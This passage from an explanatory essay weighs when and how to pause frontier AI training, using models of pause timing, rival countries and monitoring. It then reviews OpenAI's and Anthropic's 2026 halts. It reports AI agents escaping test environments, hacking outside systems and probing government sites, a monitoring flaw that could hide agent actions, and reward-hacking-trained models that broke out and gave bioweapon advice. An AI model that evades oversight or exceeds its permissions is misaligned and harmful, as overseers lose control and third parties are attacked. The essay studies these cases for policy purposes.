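Gan's standard scenario favours pausing at the start, while Bostrom wants developers to hurry first and pause later. They disagree mainly about how safety research works. In the standard scenario, Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that lessons from early AI models still apply to later ones. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most from the finished system.

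Gan tested the alternative by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best start for a 12-month pause moved from the beginning to month 9.2. The later pause left a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate one, so starting too early added only three percentage points of risk. Starting too late is more dangerous, because half the increase in capability comes in the last three months and the company may not know how close it is to the end.

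A pause can also start too late to keep the hazard under the ceiling. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling of 0.0492 a month shortly after month 13, and later research cannot undo that breach.

### Pausing without safety research

A pause can change the risk in two opposite ways even if nobody learns anything during it. It adds state risk because people spend longer with the existing AI model. But it can also reduce the risk from the later, more dangerous stages, because chips keep accumulating and the company can go through those stages faster once it resumes.

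In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the company waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. The probability of catastrophe falls by nearly five percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything. The two effects cancel if the pause starts at month 12.8, and starting it any later raises the risk.

The saving of 0.201 depends on the assumption that an increase in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Many people fear that a stockpile of unused chips would cause a sudden, more dangerous jump when a pause ended. If very fast progress is more dangerous per step than moderate progress, even an early pause without safety research could do harm.

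Slowing down without learning anything is worse than halting early, because it lengthens the time spent with every AI model, including the most dangerous ones. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while making companies do their research with older AI models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes near the end.

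### How much to spend

Spending money is the other way to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies commonly value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income for the average American. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or 5 to 6 percent of national income per person.

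That figure is the value of removing the whole 1 percent risk. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth spending only about half a percent of income. Jones accounts for partial reductions in risk in a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, reports that 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, its timing and the effect of spending. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or money could not reduce it.

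For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those infected. People could already see that danger, and they may pay much less to prevent one that many of them doubt is real.

Jones and Bostrom both count only people alive today, and their conclusions are compatible. Bostrom asks when to accept the remaining risk, and Jones asks how much to spend on reducing it. Spending that speeds up safety research can also shorten the wait. In Bostrom's example with a starting risk of 50 percent, if the risk falls by 50 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the best wait drops from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to 3.4 percent.

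### Pausing while a rival continues

The calculation so far assumes that the developer has no competitors. If others continue training, one developer's pause may only change who takes the risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and does half as much to make its AI safe.

The leader can pause for longer than its six-month lead. In this scenario, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

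| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80 percent |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29 percent |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 percent |

On these figures, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause by acting alone. An agreement matters mainly because it allows a longer pause.

Both results depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong, including the size of the lead. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which of today's developers is ahead, and puts any lead at a few months. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but a lead that short leaves little time for the work.

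The other assumption is that the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the second country's development remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

An agreement to pause also has to hold when each country could gain by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other waits, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a race.

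Suppose inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, and the other country resumes the race if they do. The expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain of catching it, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Cheating gets harder to deter as a pause continues. Chips keep accumulating, so a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up, but one that starts a year later would need 8.6 months, and two years later 5.7. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect cheating and must check more often. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. That figure isn't a forecast, because the payoffs are invented, but the shrinking response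 time doesn't depend on them.

Companies in one country have a similar problem. Gilson quotes Jones, who says each laboratory reasons that it should stay in the race because slowing down alone would change little and it may be safer than the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that compete for a prize while sharing the danger. In every case it reports, removing the competition for the prize as the first step closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

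### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can go ahead too often even if none of them wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each relies on personal judgement, the group will act more often than it should. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply more favourable to acting alone, explains that the people who most underestimate the harm are the most likely to act.

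Suppose five developers could each start a training run that is in fact too dangerous, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67 percent.

If they agreed to start only when at least three of the five thought it safe, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. The improvement would be smaller if they relied on the same data and tended to make the same mistakes.

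Giving every regulator a veto can stop too many safe training runs. If any one of five regulators can stop a safe run, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they will stop it 67 percent of the time. Requiring unanimous approval therefore makes sense when a wrong start would be far worse than a wrong halt. That is plausible if the catastrophe would be irreversible, but less plausible to someone who accepts Bostrom's account of the harm caused by delay.

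Developers may also disagree because they face different dangers. If humanity faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the formula for its survival justifies launching once the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9 percent. A government that cares mainly about its own survival and sees a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch once the AI risk has fallen to 8.7 percent. Better safety research could make things worse for a while if it lowered the risk enough for that government to launch but not enough for a launch to be in everyone's interest.

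### Which inputs change the answer

Each row of the table changes only one input. From the third row on, the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's and Binder's formulas is 10 percent a year unless the row gives a different one.

| Input | Value that favours going ahead | Value that favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy after success, with a 50 percent risk and a choice of now or never | 1,400 years: launch | 60 years: never launch |
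| Discount rate, with a 50 percent risk that never falls | None: launch now | 3 percent a year: never launch |
| Yearly fall in a risk that starts at 50 percent | 1 percent: launch now | 10 percent: wait 9.4 years |
| Whose future counts, with a 10 percent risk | People now alive: launch now | Humanity's survival, with other dangers at 0.1 percent a year: wait 22 years |
| Start of a pause in Gan's scenario, with the usual safety research | After month 15.9: the pause raises the risk | Before month 15.9: the pause lowers it |
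| What researchers learn during a pause that starts in month 14 | Nothing: the pause raises the risk | The usual amount: the pause lowers it |
| Time a rival needs to catch up, for a lone pause of six months | 4.4 months: the leader loses its lead | 12 months: the leader keeps it |

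## How training runs have been halted in practice

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed parts of their training four times. Neither company's August announcement contains a calculation like Bostrom's or Gan's, and press reports of the later halts don't mention one.

In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. Another model got out on 20 September, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Anthropic's models had also acted on real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security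 efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier reinforcement learning. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pre-training run, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
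| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident, then signs of dangerous hacking ability in an unreleased model | A model got out of a test environment | Incidents during security tests | No specific incident |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Pre-training of the next model |
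| What continued | Smaller runs, other research and products | Public services | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Use of existing models |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 6 to 11 days | Several weeks, but longer for some tasks | At least six weeks |
| Condition for resuming | Better safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | A confirmed fix and further attempts to defeat the safeguards | New monitoring, plus manual review of some tasks | Enough progress on safety |
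| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Probability of catastrophe | None stated | None reported | None stated | None reported |

### What set off the halts

OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

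The two-week pause began in late July, before the evidence about Astra arrived on 7 August, so the dates don't fit a pause triggered by a threshold set in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in a remark that the newsletter thezvi reprinted.

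Because of the threshold, OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in its most secure research environments after 7 August, and many of Astra's tasks stayed on hold until engineers had moved them there. The company acted on evidence it called preliminary, in line with the Rio principle. Of all the halts, this restriction came closest to following a limit set beforehand, though the limit was a level of ability rather than a probability.

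The other halts before November were responses to incidents. This trial-and-error approach was possible only because the incidents were survivable. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) welcomed the summer pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

### Where the computing power went

Halting work on one model may hardly slow a company down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted Astra, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. That rise offset about 85 percent of the fall.

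These figures imply that the total computing power in use fell by only about 2 percent. Suppose Astra-class models had been using 100 units. They lost 59.2 units, and other models gained 85 percent of that, or 50.3. If 50.3 units was a 17.2 percent rise, the other models must have been using about 292 units before. The total fell from 392 units to 383.

The restriction could still have reduced the danger, because the other models were presumably less capable than Astra. But researchers may have used the computing power to develop methods that will make Astra's successors stronger. OpenAI says debates about the pace of AI should consider what companies do with computing power that new controls free up.

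September's halt went further, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the company's public API kept running. OpenAI reduced state risk as well as step risk by restricting the models' use inside the company. Anthropic's November delay postpones the step risk of a new model but doesn't reduce state risk, because the existing models remain in use.

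### Who decided it was safe to resume

On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its test environments and wider monitoring. Staff were to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. 33 days later, another model got out of its test environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot reports that the run continued another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

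Kahn concluded that the August improvements were insufficient. One incident is little evidence, but we can work out how much it should count. If the improvements had cut such escapes to an average of one a year, the chance of at least one within 33 days would have been

1 − e^(−33/365) = 9 percent.

If escapes were still happening about once a month, the chance would have been 66 percent. The September incident therefore favours the monthly rate by more than seven to one.

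By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This provides plenty of data for the first step of an event tree, but there is no such record for the later steps, from an escape to a catastrophe.

After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed the fix and made further attempts to defeat its own safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider with access could check whether OpenAI had confirmed the fix and made those attempts, but not how confident it was.

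OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. They had the same role as Calogero's red team, but they were run by the company that wanted to resume. OpenAI did abandon the run in which the model had got out, and planned a new one with more alignment training.

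The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed. The day before, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

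Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses large numbers of practice tasks, some of which reward a model for cheating. By April the company was adding tasks faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks, and each repaired task had to pass a new review before going back into training. No escape prompted this earlier halt, and its condition for resuming was more definite because an outsider could have checked whether it was met.

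Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by deliberately training a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It would also give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Models without this training misbehaved less in the simulated hacking tests. Like the nitrogen measurements at Oak Ridge, the experiment tested a suspected cause of danger under safer conditions.

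The review missed some problems. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the July incidents happened after the freeze. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

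### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the November delay. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. The delay would halve a three-month lead. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which suggests that investors were untroubled, though the shares may have risen for other reasons.

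*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites Amodei's prediction of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Press reports of the six-week delay do not include an estimate of how much it would reduce that risk. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a six-week pause at the start lowers a 75 percent risk by four or five percentage points.

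The delay has a date and a condition for resuming. The condition is that Anthropic is satisfied, but neither ABC News nor *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports what would satisfy the company.

### What the companies' own rules say

As of December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies. Eight set conditions for halting a model's development and nine set conditions for halting its release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Cohere set neither kind of condition. Amazon, xAI and Naver set conditions only for release, which would not prevent a model from causing harm during training.

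Even the rules on development leave a lot to the company's judgement. Meta promised to stop if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with Critical abilities, even if it never planned to release the model. Neither passage gives a figure for the risk that may remain. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets each developer define its own thresholds.

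METR's count includes Anthropic's commitment to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with promises to put safeguards in place and publish its safety evaluations, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

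The benefit of pausing alone depends on how far ahead a company is and how quickly others can catch up. In Gan's scenario, a leader that paused alone for a year got nearly all the benefit of a joint pause, though a shorter lead or a stronger rival could have changed that. Anthropic's November delay also shows that a company can withstand pausing alone for a few weeks.

The decision has drawn criticism. In November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the dropped commitment.

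A promise to stop matters most when competition pressures a company to continue, and Anthropic dropped its promise because of that pressure. The company can still pause whenever it chooses, but outsiders can no longer cite a published threshold to argue that it should have paused.

### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project has proposed rules that would apply to every leading company in the United States. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest of four options and moving on to harder ones, using either the second or the third but not both:

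1. Halt all improvement of the most capable models for a time, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
3. Let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research.
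4. Limit the existential risk from each company, for example to less than 1 percent a month.

The second option specifies what companies must do with the computing power they can no longer use for training, which addresses a problem that OpenAI's figures illustrate. To stop companies from passing off other research as safety work, it would require them to publish their safety results and most of the code, so any discovery that made AI more capable would also help their competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

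The first three options are easier to enforce because they don't require a probability estimate, but they slow safe and dangerous work alike. A risk limit would reward a company for withdrawing a model that misbehaved or for choosing a safer design. But it would require a risk estimate, checks by outside assessors and a threshold set beforehand, and no halt in 2026 had all three.

The main weakness of the risk limit is how the group chose it. The group started from its example of a 40 percent takeover risk, or a cumulative hazard of 0.51, under regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China. It then divided that hazard among three companies over 18 months to get 0.0095 per company per month, or about 1 percent.

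The group therefore based the limit on what it thinks regulators could achieve, not on how much risk the benefits would justify. If a takeover killed everyone, a 1 percent risk would mean 80 million expected deaths per company every month. Per hour, that risk is about 14,000 times the American aviation limit for a catastrophic failure, and the outcome is far worse. Someone who accepts Bostrom's calculation for people now alive could still defend the limit, but someone who counts future generations would want a much lower one.

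Like Gan's hazard ceiling, a monthly limit lets the total risk grow if development takes longer. The AI Futures Project also warns that because risk estimates involve judgement, a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder under a rule that gave every company the same limit on computing power.

### Waiting periods and limits on intelligence

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, though ABC News does not report what probability of catastrophe would lead it to stop.

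Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. According to Lotz, Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The AI Futures Project's nine months is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's proposed wait.

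A fixed wait is easy to check, and it gives testers time to find problems before a model can pass them on to its successor. But its value depends on what testers can learn in that time. METR's review of Anthropic's August report took 113 days to appear, so a 90-day wait would have ended 23 days before the review could make a difference. Requiring a finished review would avoid this problem, but it would let a slow reviewer hold up a company indefinitely.

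On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports that the limits would change over time and that companies would share safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Such a limit resembles a capability threshold, but intelligence is harder to measure than a specific ability such as hacking. A limit that can rise also needs a rule for when to raise it, or companies could raise it whenever a new model was about to reach it.

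David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control. The charge is plausible, because large companies can afford tests and assessments that might ruin a small competitor, and Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its own industry. But a compulsory wait before using new models for research would most hurt the companies that rely on them most, including Anthropic.

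Sacks's charge is about who gains from the rules. If true, it would be a good reason to keep the companies from choosing their own thresholds and assessors, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the next training run is. Trump had already said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China.

Without a law, companies that agree to slow down together may get into legal trouble. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful" and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing.

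### An international halt

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI models.

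The upper limit is below the computing power used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit, and the example run with 400 billion weights described earlier would take 36 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it produces a dangerous model. Better methods also let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so the agreement would also restrict some research. To make secret training difficult, it would ban keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

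The draft explicitly rests on the judgement that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance at around that level, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The 10 percent figure comes from surveys and personal estimates, so it has their weaknesses. But for anyone who accepts the comparison with nuclear power, the argument would be almost as strong at 1 percent.

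People who accept Bostrom's calculation would disagree, because by that calculation launching immediately can be the better choice at a 10 percent risk if only people now alive count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse the powers they gained. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

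The halt is a pause, meant to last until people can develop superintelligence safely. A public statement from late 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, suggests lifting it only once there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientists would still have to decide what level of risk counts as safe. If a 10 percent risk is too high, the governments enforcing the halt would need to agree on a lower figure before they knew which country stood to gain most from restarting.
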